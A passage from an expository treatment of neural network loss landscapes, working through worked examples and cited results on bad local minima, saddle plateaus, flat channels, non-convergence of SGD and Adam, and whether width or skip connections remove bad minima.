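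The loss had between 3 and 13 real critical points in each of 2,000 random trials. It had a single local minimum in 597 trials and two to four in the other 1,403. The trials used changes of coordinates that mix all nine entries of W at random, whereas correlated training inputs only multiply W by a matrix on one side. The trials therefore show that bad minima are common among convex quadratic losses, but they don't measure how common bad minima are in practice.

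A loss that weights some errors more heavily than others is enough to create one. Let a network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs have the target diag(1, 2), and weight the off-diagonal errors by k:

½[(w₁₁ − 1)² + (w₂₂ − 2)² + k(w₁₂² + w₂₁²)].

Near diag(1, 0), a matrix of rank 1 with off-diagonal entries p and q must have w₂₂ = pq/w₁₁. To second order, the loss is

2 + ½(w₁₁ − 1)² + ½k(p² + q²) − 2pq.

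For k = 1 (ordinary squared error), this falls along p = q, so the point is a saddle. For k greater than 2, it rises in every direction, so diag(1, 0) is a local minimum with loss 2, although diag(0, 2) has loss ½. A large k forces the off-diagonal entries towards zero, and the network can then fit only one of the two diagonal entries. The single ReLU unit with targets 1 and 2 had the same problem, and its two minima had the same losses, 2 and ½.

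Neither guarantee covers cross-entropy with a narrow layer. They also require the loss to depend on the weights only through their product, which weight decay does not. With three weights, the penalised loss

½(abc − 1)² + (β/2)(a² + b² + c²)

is approximately ½ − abc + (β/2)(a² + b² + c²) near the origin. The quadratic term dominates there, so for any β > 0 the origin is a local minimum with loss ½. For β = 0.1, setting all three weights to 1 gives a loss of only 0.15. With two weights the origin remains a saddle for β < 1, because ab is also quadratic. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) classifies all critical points of a penalised problem of this type and constructs a bad local minimum for a product of four matrices.

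### Normalised and convolutional networks

Weight normalisation changes the parameterisation but not the set of functions the network can represent. In the version that Trager and colleagues study, the network divides every weight matrix except the last by its norm. They prove that the normalised network's critical points represent exactly the same functions as the ordinary network's critical points where none of these matrices is zero.

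For the slope example, the normalised network is f(x) = b · (a/|a|) · x, with a ≠ 0. Its critical points are b = 1 with a > 0 and b = −1 with a < 0, and all of them fit perfectly. The saddle at the origin disappears because normalisation excludes a = 0.

Convolutional networks have a different function set. A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Kohn, Merkh and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks*, treat the entries of a filter as the coefficients of a polynomial, so that composing two layers means multiplying two polynomials. With two filters of size 2, the result is

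(ax + b)(cx + d) = Ax² + Bx + C.

If a quadratic Ax² + Bx + C is a product of two real linear factors, then B² ≥ 4AC. The network can produce the filters (1, 2, 1) and (1, −2, 1), but not their average (1, 0, 1), because x² + 1 has no real roots. If the filters move one position at a time, a linear convolutional network can produce every filter of the combined size exactly when at most one layer has a filter of even size.

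The missing filters can cause bad minima even for squared error. Suppose that the three inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the target filter is (1, 0, 1.5). The loss is then

½[(ac − 1)² + (ad + bc)² + (bd − 1.5)²].

At a = c = 1 and b = d = 0, the combined filter is (1, 0, 0) and the loss is 1.125. Small values of b and d raise the loss by about ½(b² + d² − bd), which is positive unless both are zero. Small changes to a and c as well do not bring the loss below 1.125, so this is a local minimum. But the loss is only ½ at a = c = 0, b = 1 and d = 1.5. A fully connected linear network with one output has no bad minima, so restricting the weights to a convolution creates this one.

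The bad filter corresponds to the polynomial x², which has a double root, and both layers have the same filter. Kohn and colleagues prove that every critical point that is not a global minimum has repeated roots. They found bad local minima in these networks, which answered a 1989 question about linear networks that are not fully connected.

The critical points also depend on the stride, the step by which a filter moves. Kohn, Montúfar and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks*, study networks in which every stride that affects the function set is larger than 1. For squared error and almost all sufficiently large datasets, every critical point that represents a nonzero function is pure. Spurious critical points can therefore occur only at the zero function, but pure critical points can still be bad minima.

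### Adding an activation function

With a nonlinear activation function, the factorisation itself can cause bad local minima. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer that raise each unit's input to a fixed power. In one dimension, a single unit with a square activation computes c(wx)², and for the target x² at x = 1 the loss is

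½(cw² − 1)².

The product cw² can take any real value, so the set of functions is convex and the loss has no bad minima over it. But w = 0, c = −1 is a bad local minimum in the weights. For all nearby weights, c is negative, so the output is at most 0 and the loss is at least ½. The argument for linear networks needs nearby weights that compute the same function and have a nonzero gradient. Here, nearby weights compute the same function only if w = 0, and the gradient is zero at all of them.

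Arjevani and colleagues construct such minima for every even power and any number of hidden units, and show that gradient flow cannot avoid them from some starting regions. In the example, gradient flow keeps c² − w²/2 constant. Starting from c = −1 and w = 0.5, this quantity is 0.875, so c can never cross zero. As w shrinks to 0, c approaches about −0.94 and the loss approaches ½.

Marchetti and colleagues report that, with power activations, spurious critical points in fully connected networks can be local minima with positive probability. In convolutional networks, they occur only at the zero function. Bad minima also depend on the target. According to *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (2026), earlier work found no bad local minima for square activations when the target is a non-constant affine function (a linear function plus a constant).

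In a ReLU network the argument fails for another reason. At the stuck point of the two-point example, neither unit responds at x = −1, and no small change to the weights can make one respond. But in a linear network, if a combination of hidden units is zero for every input, an arbitrarily small change to the first layer can make it respond.

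## Do bad local minima exist in nonlinear networks, and does training end in them?

Our examples of bad local minima have all been in tiny nonlinear networks with either ReLU or square activations. Larger networks with smooth activations also have bad local minima. But such a minimum only matters for training if gradient descent is likely to reach it, and existence theorems don't establish whether it is.

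### From one sigmoid unit to almost every activation function

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is smooth and always increasing, but a single sigmoid unit can still have exponentially many bad local minima. Auer and colleagues showed this in 1996, as Ding, Li and Sun (2019) recount in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*.

This can happen with a single sigmoid unit, f(x) = σ(wx), trained on two examples, with target 0.3 at x = 10 and target 0.7 at x = 0.1. A weight of about −0.085 fits the first example, and a weight of about 8.47 fits the second. The loss has a minimum of about 0.02 near w = −0.085. As w increases, the loss rises to about 0.26, then falls to a second minimum of 0.245 near w = 8.47. At the second minimum, the unit's output at x = 10 is so close to 1 that it hardly changes with w, so the error on that example has almost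 no effect on the gradient.

With d inputs, we can place one such pair of examples on each coordinate axis. The loss on each pair depends on only one input weight, so the total loss is a sum of d functions, each of a different weight and each with two minima. This gives 2^d local minima, only one of which is global.

In this example no weight fits both data points. Auer and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, every local minimum is global if the unit can fit the data exactly. Later work therefore looked for bad minima in networks that can fit their data:

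- Safran and Shamir (2018) used a computer-assisted proof to find them in ReLU networks of 6 to 20 units with Gaussian inputs.
- Yun and colleagues (2018) found them for some smooth activation functions, in a network with two hidden units and three particular data points.

In 2019, Ding and colleagues proved more generally that, for almost all choices of the training inputs, there are targets for which the squared error has a bad local minimum. The network can have any depth and width, as long as its last hidden layer has at least two units. The training set must contain more than d²/2 + 3d/2 examples, where d is the input dimension. The activation function only has to be smooth around some point where its value, slope and second derivative are all nonzero. Every continuous function is arbitrarily close to one that meets this condition.

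They had first conjectured the opposite, that wide networks with typical activation functions have no bad local minima. They proved this for one and two data points, under conditions that the sigmoid meets. The ReLU does not meet them, which is why the two-point example can have a stuck point. The proof failed for three data points, which led them to the counterexample.

### How to build a bad minimum with a smooth activation

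A network with one hidden layer of three or more sigmoid units with biases can fit three points exactly. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, we can still build a bad local minimum in four steps.

1. Set every input weight to 0 and every bias to 1. Each unit then outputs σ(1) ≈ 0.731 whatever the input. Give all units the same positive output weight, chosen so that the network outputs 2/3 everywhere. For three units this weight is about 0.304. The residual is (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and the loss is 1/3.

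2. Change one unit's input weight by a small amount s and its bias by a small amount t. Its output becomes approximately

 σ(1 + t) + σ′(1 + t) · sx + ½σ″(1 + t) · s²x²,

 which is a constant plus a line plus a parabola.

3. If the predictions change by Δf, the loss changes by ½‖Δf‖² + Σ_i r_i Δf_i. The first term is never negative. Constants and lines contribute nothing to the second term, because Σ r_i = 0 and Σ r_i x_i = 0. Only the parabola is left, and Σ r_i x_i² = −2/3.

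4. The sigmoid curves downwards for positive z, so σ″(1 + t) is negative. The output weights are positive and stay positive under small changes. Each unit therefore adds a positive multiple of s² to the loss. The terms we left out are of order s³, which is smaller, so no small change of the weights lowers the loss.

Fitting the data requires a curve that bends upwards, but small changes to these weights can only bend the function downwards. To bend it upwards, some unit would need a negative output weight or a negative bias, and the current weights are not close to either.

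Ding and colleagues extend this idea to any number of layers. They choose the weights so that every small change to them moves the predictions into the half of prediction space away from the targets.

The construction depends on the exact targets. If we raise the target at x = 1 from 1 to 1.1, Σ r_i x_i is no longer zero, and gradient descent can improve the fit by tilting the function. The general theorem has the same weakness, because the targets it uses form a set of measure zero for given inputs. A second theorem avoids this weakness for sigmoid networks with one input and one hidden layer. If there are more than five examples and at least as many hidden units as examples, bad minima exist for a set of targets with positive measure. This result refuted a well-known earlier theorem that such networks have no bad local minima.

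With activation functions that have a straight piece, such as the ReLU, bad local minima can occur without specially chosen targets. On the same three points, give every ReLU unit an input weight of 0 and a bias of 1, and choose the output weights so that the network outputs 2/3. Every unit is then active at all three inputs and stays active after any small change to the parameters. The predictions therefore stay on a straight line, and no straight line has a loss below 1/3. Ding and colleagues use this approach to show that deep networks have bad minima for almost all data that the network can fit, provided there are enough examples and every hidden layer is wider than the input.

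### How often training ends in a bad minimum

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli measured this for small ReLU networks in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (ICML 2026). In their setup, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network whose units have perpendicular weight vectors. All output weights are fixed at 1, and the loss is averaged over the full Gaussian distribution of inputs. Because this loss depends only on the inner products between weight vectors, Huang and colleagues could follow gradient flow exactly with a small set of equations.

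They started from 10,000 random initialisations for a teacher with 17 units. The runs that missed the global minimum mostly ended at a few distinct loss levels. Each level corresponds to a number of student units that point away from the teacher units they should match:

| Reversed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
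| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Reversed units persist because the other units compensate for them. Suppose a teacher unit points along u and the matching student unit points along −u. Since max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z, the student's output is too low by u · x, a linear function, and the other units can supply most of it. If each of n other units adds 2u/n to its input weights, its output changes by (2/n)u · x wherever it is active. About half of the units are active at any given input, so together they add roughly u · x.

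Once the other units have adjusted, the gradient is zero, and turning the reversed unit slightly no longer reduces the loss. The other units must compensate more for each additional reversed unit, and beyond a certain number the arrangement becomes unstable.

Adding one student unit removes the minima that have a single reversed unit. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of effect by adding an inactive unit to a network at a bad minimum and then slightly disturbing all the weights. The network escaped the minimum with the extra unit but returned to it without one. Minima with two or more reversed units can survive the addition of a unit, but the new minimum differs from the old one with an inactive unit added.

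The paper's figures are not fully consistent. A second table, which compares training methods, gives success rates for plain gradient descent of 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% with 17, 18 and 19 student units. The appendix gives a third figure for 18 units, 57.50%, with another 5.62% of runs not yet at any minimum. It has no entry for 19 units and does not explain the gap between the two rates reported for that size, 77.50% and 99.63%. The higher rate seems more plausible because the paper's histogram of final losses for 19 units is concentrated near zero. Training the output weights as well gave a similar rate of 99.48%.

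The appendix also covers other sizes, again with 10,000 starts each. These are the percentages of runs that reached the global minimum:

| Teacher units | Student of equal size | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98.82 | – |
| 7 | 94.37 | – |
| 8 | 86.09 | 99.74 |
| 9 | 78.53 | 98.95 |
| 10 | 66.38 | 97.26 |
| 11 | 55.92 | 94.25 |
| 12 | 45.12 | 91.42 |
| 13 | 35.93 | 87.46 |
| 14 | 28.08 | 81.16 |
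| 15 | 21.81 | 75.36 |
| 16 | 17.44 | 65.47 |
| 17 | 13.18 | 57.50 |
| 18 | 9.51 | 52.62 |
| 19 | 7.38 | 44.24 |
| 20 | 5.21 | – |

When the student has as many units as the teacher, bad minima are therefore a minor problem at 6 units but the usual outcome at 20. Adding one unit to the student raises the success rate at every teacher size from 8 to 19 units, by 14 to 54 percentage points. Even with the extra unit, the rate falls steadily as the teacher grows, from 99.74% at 8 units to 44.24% at 19.

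Preventing compensation does not make training succeed. When Huang and colleagues forced the student's weight vectors to stay perpendicular and of fixed length, minima with reversed units could not form, but with 17 units training never reached the global minimum. The mechanism also depends on the activation function. Reversed units appeared with the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, but in a few runs with a sigmoid-shaped activation, the local minima had no reversed units.

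These results describe an idealised problem with unlimited data and a target that the student can match exactly, but they show that ordinary gradient descent from random starting points can end in bad local minima most of the time. They also apply to stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples if the step size is small enough for it to follow gradient flow.

### Plateaus made by duplicated units

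Training can also stall at points that are not local minima. Fukumizu and Amari showed in 2000 that every critical point of a small network produces a line of critical points in a larger one. The line comes from copying one hidden unit, along with its input weights w, and splitting its output weight c between the two copies as γc and (1 − γ)c. The function stays the same for every γ.

The gradient also stays zero. A unit's parameter gradient consists of G(w) and c∇G(w), where G is the first variation. If both are zero for the original unit and c is not zero, then ∇G(w) is also zero, so the gradient is zero for both copies, whatever their output weights.

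Whether a point on this line is a minimum or a saddle depends on what happens when the copies separate. Move the first copy by (1 − γ)δ and the second by −γδ. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and to second order the loss changes by

½γ(1 − γ) · δᵀHδ, with H = c∇²G(w).

H is the inner Hessian again. In their 2026 paper, Ding and colleagues use it to classify these plateaus for smooth activation functions. If the small network is at a local minimum with nonzero loss, there are three main cases:

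- If H is positive definite (δᵀHδ > 0 for every nonzero δ), the points with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles.
- If H is negative definite, the points with γ below 0 or above 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles.
- If δᵀHδ is positive for some δ and negative for others, every point on the line is a saddle.

If the small network is at a saddle, duplicating a unit gives only saddles. The theorem also covers more than two copies of a unit. The stuck point in the two-point example is a duplicated ReLU unit, but G is zero everywhere near w in that example, so H is zero and every way of dividing the output weight between the copies gives a local minimum.

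In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of one to five hidden units to convergence on a two-dimensional regression task. Without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended on the stable part of a plateau where the network computes the same function as a smaller one. With biases, almost all the stable parts disappeared.

### Channels that look like minima

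Near these lines, Martinelli and colleagues found long channels in which the loss falls extremely slowly. Along a channel, the input weights of two units approach each other while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative. Let the input weights be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ has length 1. Apart from a part that behaves like a single ordinary unit, the pair computes

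(a/2ε) · [σ((w + εΔ) · x) − σ((w − εΔ) · x)].

As ε shrinks, this difference quotient approaches a(Δ · x)σ′(w · x), the derivative of a hidden unit in the direction Δ. This limit is a linear function multiplied by a gate, σ′(w · x). No pair of these units with finite weights computes it exactly, so the network can keep improving its fit by moving the input weights closer together and making the output weights larger.

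The loss soon falls very slowly along the channel. The gap between the loss and its limit is proportional to ε², and the output weights grow like 1/ε, so the slope is proportional to ε³. When the output weights are ten times larger, the slope is a thousand times smaller.

Gradient descent with a fixed step size gets stuck even earlier. The channel's walls get steeper along its length, with curvature proportional to 1/ε². On a parabola with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the steps diverge if λ is greater than 2/η. Training therefore cannot go much further once ε has shrunk to roughly the order of √η. In a small test problem, both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, entered the channels but stalled near their start.

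Such a run appears to have reached a flat local minimum, but the loss could still fall. Martinelli and colleagues found channels with several activation functions and datasets, and in networks with up to three hidden layers. Channels were more common when the target function was rougher. Runs that ended in channels had about the same losses as those that ended at ordinary minima, so a channel is not necessarily a bad place to stop. In the small test problem, the best possible fit was at the infinite end of a channel, so no finite weights were optimal.

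There is no general proof that the channels lead to minima at infinity. The evidence is that the solvers never converged in them, and that the loss kept falling when Martinelli and colleagues repeatedly jumped further along them by shrinking ε.

### Theorems that Adam and stochastic gradient descent miss the global minimum

Several theorems state that training fails to reach a global minimum, often with a probability close to 1. They rely on ReLU units that are inactive from the start. If a unit in the first hidden layer outputs zero for every possible input, its slope is also zero, so the derivatives for all its weights are zero. Stochastic gradient descent therefore never changes these weights. Neither does Adam, because its steps depend on averages of past gradients, which are all zero.

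Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume that

- the loss is the squared error averaged over the whole input distribution, which covers a cube;
- the target function is continuous, and no network of the given width can represent it exactly;
- the input weights and biases start at independent random values that can be close to zero.

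As the width grows, the probability that the loss stays above its lowest possible value tends to 1, because a wide network almost certainly starts with some inactive units. The best network of a given width uses all its units, since one more active unit always improves an imperfect fit.

For one input between −1 and 1, a unit with input weight w and bias b is inactive on the whole interval if b < −|w|. If w and b are independent standard normals at initialization, this has probability 1/4, so a network with ten hidden units starts with at least one inactive unit about 94% of the time.

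In high dimensions, units that are inactive on the whole cube are extremely rare. On the cube from −1 to 1 in 100 dimensions, such a unit's bias must be below minus the sum of the absolute values of its 100 weights. If the weights and bias are drawn from a standard normal distribution, fewer than one unit in 10¹⁵ meets this condition. The theorem still holds as the width goes to infinity, but its mechanism would not operate at any practical width. Real data fill only a small part of the cube, so a unit can be inactive on all of the data more easily than this estimate suggests. But if all biases start at zero and the cube contains the origin in its interior, no unit with nonzero weights starts out inactive on the whole cube.

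*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) extends the result to deep ReLU networks and to the loss on a finite training set. For any sequence of step sizes, the probability that training misses the global minimum approaches 1 at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper. But the theorem assumes that, with probability tending to 1, the lowest attainable training loss is above zero, so it does not cover networks large enough to fit all their data. Since a wide enough network can fit any fixed set of distinct inputs exactly, the training set has to grow along with the network for the assumption to hold.

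A different failure occurs when a whole layer is inactive. The network then outputs the same value for every input, and training cannot change this. *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks* (2020) gives a simple case in which all weights and biases are negative, so the second hidden layer receives only negative inputs and all its units output zero. The paper estimates the probability that random initialisation makes the whole network inactive, and shows that training fails if the number of random restarts does not grow fast enough.

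Do, Jentzen and Riekert prove in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) that the probability of failure is above zero for every fully connected network with at least one hidden layer and an activation function that is constant on some interval. The result requires the best prediction to vary with the input, but holds even if the network can represent that prediction exactly. They call the result "rather weak" because the probability of failure can be tiny. In our one-dimensional example with ten hidden units, all ten are inactive in about one start in a million. The probability approaches 1 only for networks that are very deep relative to their width.

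### What a low training loss shows

In practice, networks with many more parameters than examples often reach a training loss close to zero. This is consistent with the non-convergence theorems, because some exclude networks that can fit all their data, and the others allow a probability of failure too small to notice. Even where failure is almost certain, the theorems do not establish how far the final loss is from the lowest possible one. If the lowest loss is 0.0100 and training ends at 0.0101, it has missed the global minimum, but the difference hardly matters. Do and colleagues (2024) and Jentzen and Riekert both stress that training may still succeed by reaching nearly optimal points.

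If a loss cannot be negative, a low final value shows that training did not end in a seriously bad minimum. For example, if the squared error is 0.001, no setting of the weights can reduce it by more than 0.001. This is true whether training stopped at a minimum, at a saddle or in a channel.

A network can reach a low loss in one run and still have bad minima elsewhere. The sigmoid network with three data points has a local minimum with loss 1/3 at every width from three units up, even if every random start leads to a perfect fit. Ding and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about two experiments on image classifiers that found no barriers between different global minima. These results are evidence against bad basins surrounded by higher loss, but flat bad minima could still exist.

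Training can end at a high loss without reaching a bad minimum, because the network may be too small to fit the data, or training may have slowed down near a saddle or in a channel. Telling these cases apart requires examining the gradient, the curvature and the weights, as Martinelli and colleagues did for small networks. They expect channels in large transformer and convolutional networks too, but had not yet measured how often training enters them.

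For large language models, the final training loss alone is not enough to tell whether training ended in a bad local minimum, because the lowest average loss the same network could reach is unknown. On a large corpus, that minimum is well above zero because the next word of a text is often unpredictable.

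## Does a wider network remove the bad local minima?

Extra hidden units make training less likely to end in a bad local minimum, but they do not always remove such minima from the loss. The theorems showing that width helps describe training from typical random starts, often in the limit of infinitely many units. The counterexamples are bad local minima at particular settings of the weights, and these can exist at every width whether or not training reaches them.

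### Extra units in the two-point example

At the stuck point, both hidden units have input weight 1 and output weight 0.5, so the network outputs 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. Adding a third unit with output weight 0 leaves the function unchanged. If the new unit's input weight is −1, the derivative of the loss with respect to its output weight is G(−1) = −1, so gradient descent raises that output weight and f(−1) increases. Gradient flow then reaches a perfect fit, with the third unit at about w = −1.27 and c = 0.79.

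If the third unit instead has input weight +1, then G(1) = 0, all six partial derivatives are zero, and the network stays stuck. A thousand units with positive input weights can be stuck the same way.

In a wide network, random initialisation is unlikely to give all the input weights the same sign. If each of n input weights is independently positive or negative with equal probability, this happens with probability 2^(1−n). When the initial weights are small enough for both predictions to start below 1, no input weight changes sign under gradient flow, so training fails from every start where the signs all match.

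Other starts fail too, because a unit on the right side can die. Gradient flow keeps c² − w² constant for each unit. If c is negative and |c| > |w|, the input weight w shrinks to zero before the output weight c can turn positive, and the unit then contributes nothing. When c and w are drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, each unit dies this way with probability 1/4. Each unit is therefore useful at x = 1 with probability 3/8, and likewise at x = −1, so training fails to fit at least one of the two points with probability 2(5/8)ⁿ − (1/4)ⁿ.

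| Hidden units | Starts with all input weights of one sign | Starts from which training misses a point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 72% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.017% |

Width makes failure exponentially rare here, but the stuck settings exist at every width.

### When the tangent kernel stays positive definite

One general argument for width relies on the tangent kernel K. Recall that under gradient flow the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt) if the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some μ > 0. The reason is the inequality

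‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL,

which also means that the gradient can vanish only if the loss is zero. Liu, Zhu and Belkin, in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, base a general theory on this inequality. They call it the PL* condition, after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, and write it without the factor 2.

For the two-point network that starts at w = (1, −0.5) and c = (0.5, 0.4), the smallest eigenvalue rises from 0.41 to about 2.0 during training because both units grow. The loss therefore stays below 0.445 · e^(−0.82t). At the stuck point the eigenvalues are 2.5 and 0, so the inequality does not guarantee that the loss will fall.

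The bound only needs to hold within a distance ‖r₀‖/√μ of the starting parameters, where r₀ is the initial residual. √L falls by at least √(μ/2) for each unit of distance the parameters move, so training cannot take them farther than that. Liu and colleagues prove corresponding results for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, with a radius of order 1/μ.

Width helps because the kernel adds up contributions from many units. If the two-point network has n units, its output is divided by √n, and all its weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, each diagonal entry of K is an average over the units and approaches 1 as n grows. The off-diagonal entries are zero, so K approaches the identity matrix, for which both errors shrink at the same rate.

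The kernel must also stay positive definite as the weights change. With this kind of scaling, according to Liu and colleagues, the second derivatives of a wide network's outputs are of order 1/√n in a ball around the random starting weights, so the kernel's smallest eigenvalue can change only by about that much. Together with a lower bound on that eigenvalue at the start, this shows that gradient descent on a sufficiently wide network fits all its training data.

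The width these theorems require can be impractically large. *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (Liang, Sun and Srikant, 2019) mentions some that need on the order of N²⁴ units in every layer for N training examples, which is 10⁴⁸ units per layer for 100 examples. Other results need far smaller networks. *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2019) cites one in which the number of parameters grows only roughly in proportion to N.

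Liu and colleagues also argue that the condition should hold in most of parameter space. With P parameters and N predictions, the parameter settings where K is singular should form a set of dimension N − 1, which is small if P is much larger than N. In the slope example f(x) = abx, with one training input at x = 1, K = a² + b² is zero only at the origin, which has dimension 0, as expected for N = 1.

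The count assumes that the outputs depend smoothly on the parameters, so it can be badly wrong for ReLU networks. The two-point network with two units has four parameters and two predictions, so K should be singular only along curves. But K is singular whenever both input weights have the same sign, which is half of parameter space. Even with smooth activations, the points where K is singular can include bad minima. One example is the sigmoid network with identical units that Ding and colleagues' method produces, whose Jacobian has rank 2 for three training examples, however many units it has.

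The condition always fails when a network has fewer parameters than predictions, and Liu and colleagues note that very large models often have datasets of comparable size. They propose a weaker condition that applies only while the loss is above some threshold, and conjecture that many large systems satisfy it until training stops.

### Infinitely many units

When the kernel barely changes, the hidden units barely move. A different argument holds even when the units move freely, but only for networks with one hidden layer. In this argument, the network is represented as a distribution of units that changes under gradient flow.

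Suppose the units start out pointing in every direction, with output weights of both signs, and the flow converges to a distribution that is not optimal. By the optimality condition, G is then nonzero in some direction. Say it is negative at u, and consider a ReLU unit that points along u and has a positive output weight c. Its weights change at the rates

dc/dt = −‖w‖G(u) and d‖w‖/dt = −cG(u).

Both weights grow, and their sum grows exponentially at rate |G(u)|. Units near u therefore keep gaining weight, which contradicts the assumption that the flow converged. If G(u) is positive, the same happens to units with negative output weights.

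For this to work, some units must still be near u late in training. Chizat and Bach prove that a distribution covering all directions at the start continues to cover enough of them, because the flow moves units continuously and cannot remove all units from a direction in finite time. Their theorem assumes that the flow converges and that the units and the loss meet regularity conditions. It does not bound the number of units or the training time required.

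*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) applies a related approach to stochastic gradient descent on fresh examples. If training adds random noise to each step and penalises large weights, the distribution of units converges to a nearly optimal one. The noise keeps spreading the units out, so the result depends less on where they start.

No real network covers all directions when the input dimension d is high. The share of directions within 30 degrees of a given one shrinks roughly like 2^(−d), so with 100 inputs it is less than one in 10³⁰. The infinite-width theorem therefore explains why extra units help, but it doesn't guarantee that training a network of practical size will avoid bad local minima.

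### A bad minimum at every width

Zimmermann and colleagues proved in October 2026, with proofs checked in Lean, that a wider network can still have a bad local minimum. Their teacher network has two inputs and three ReLU units of mass 1, pointing at angles 0°, 150° and 240°. For every student width of three or more, the loss has a bad local minimum in which all the student's output weights are positive.

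At this minimum, the three student units have masses of about 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60 and angles of about 320°, 190° and 65°. To prove this minimum exists, Zimmermann and colleagues show that the loss is strongly convex in a small box around these values, and that its gradient at the centre is too small for the lowest point in the box to lie on its boundary. The fit cannot be perfect because the teacher's function has a crease that no student unit can reproduce.

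At this minimum, G is about −0.015 in the teacher's 240° direction, so adding a unit there with a small positive mass would lower the loss. But none of the three student units points that way, and turning any of them slightly raises the loss.

Splitting the unit at 65° into several units that keep its direction and divide its mass between them gives a minimum at a larger width. As with duplicated smooth units, this depends on how G curves, and at 65° it curves upwards. If the copies move slightly apart, merging them at their average angle cannot raise the loss. The merged network has three units and is close to the original minimum, so its loss, and therefore the split network's, is no lower than at that minimum. The new minimum is flat because mass can move between the copies without changing the function.

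Extra units are therefore redundant and add no new directions. Zimmermann and colleagues also prove that, with two inputs, a critical point with positive student masses has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. For this teacher the limit is six, however many units the student has.

However, this minimum is only slightly bad. Substituting the masses and angles into the loss formula gives about 0.0042, which is less than 0.5% of the loss of a network that outputs zero everywhere (0.97). The theorem also does not give the probability that gradient descent ends at this minimum.

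This is compatible with the infinite-width argument. A distribution concentrated on the three bad directions is stationary even with infinitely many units, so training that starts there stays there. Chizat and Bach's theorem rules out this distribution as an end point only when training starts with units in every direction. Widening a network can therefore help training from typical starting points even though the landscape still contains bad minima.

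### When an extra unit does open a way out

Splitting a unit can also turn a bad minimum into a saddle. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies ReLU student and teacher networks with Gaussian inputs and all output weights equal to 1. The teacher's k weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. If a student with at most k units is at a bad minimum, and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k, then at least one of its units can be split to give a saddle, however the split divides that unit's weight vector.

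They could not prove the condition on the lengths for all minima, so they tested it. They ran gradient descent with student and teacher networks of equal size, from 6 to 100 units, using 500 random starts at each size and another 100 starts with very large weights. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any unit at any of these minima gave a saddle.

The teacher with directions 0°, 150° and 240° behaves differently because its student has a unit where G curves upwards. One such unit is enough for a minimum to persist at larger widths. Safran and colleagues also point out that wider networks may have bad minima that do not come from splitting a smaller network's minimum. The minima with two or more reversed units that Huang and colleagues found in wider students are of this kind.

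Extra width makes the loss less well behaved near its global minima. Safran and colleagues prove that the loss is strongly convex around each global minimum when student and teacher have equally many units. With even one more student unit, it is no longer convex there, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality fails at points arbitrarily close to the global minima. This is consistent with the kernel argument, which requires more parameters than examples and so doesn't apply to the Gaussian loss, an average over infinitely many inputs. Something else must therefore make training easier in this setting, and a plausible explanation is that bad minima elsewhere disappear.

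A unit with zero output weight often gives a more direct way out of a local minimum than splitting a unit does. Its input weights can rotate without changing the network's function, and if they reach a direction where G is not zero, gradient descent can use the unit to reduce the loss. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian inputs in three or more dimensions, any local minimum containing such a unit is an exact fit. This is because G is so smooth in that setting that it cannot be zero on a whole patch of directions unless it is zero everywhere.

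The result fails in one dimension, where a unit cannot turn gradually from 1 to −1. If the teacher is a single unit with direction 1 and the student is a single unit with direction −1, a student mass of 0 is a bad local minimum with loss ¼. The third unit with w = +1 in the two-point example does not help for the same reason. In two dimensions, the result can fail if the teacher has negative output weights. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a five-unit teacher for which G is zero over a 60-degree arc, so a zero-weight unit in that arc has no nearby direction in which adding weight would reduce the loss.

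### A linear skip connection

A change of architecture can remove minima that extra width leaves in place. A linear skip connection adds a trainable linear function of the input directly to the output:

f(x) = b · x + Σ_j c_j · max(0, w_j · x).

At the stuck point of the two-point example, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is Σ_i r_i x_i = 1, so gradient descent lowers b and f(−1) rises. The network can then fit both points without moving any unit to the other side, because

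|x| = 2 max(0, x) − x.

A skip connection helps with reversed units in larger networks, again because b supplies the linear function that the other units would otherwise have to provide.

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum is then an exact fit under these conditions:

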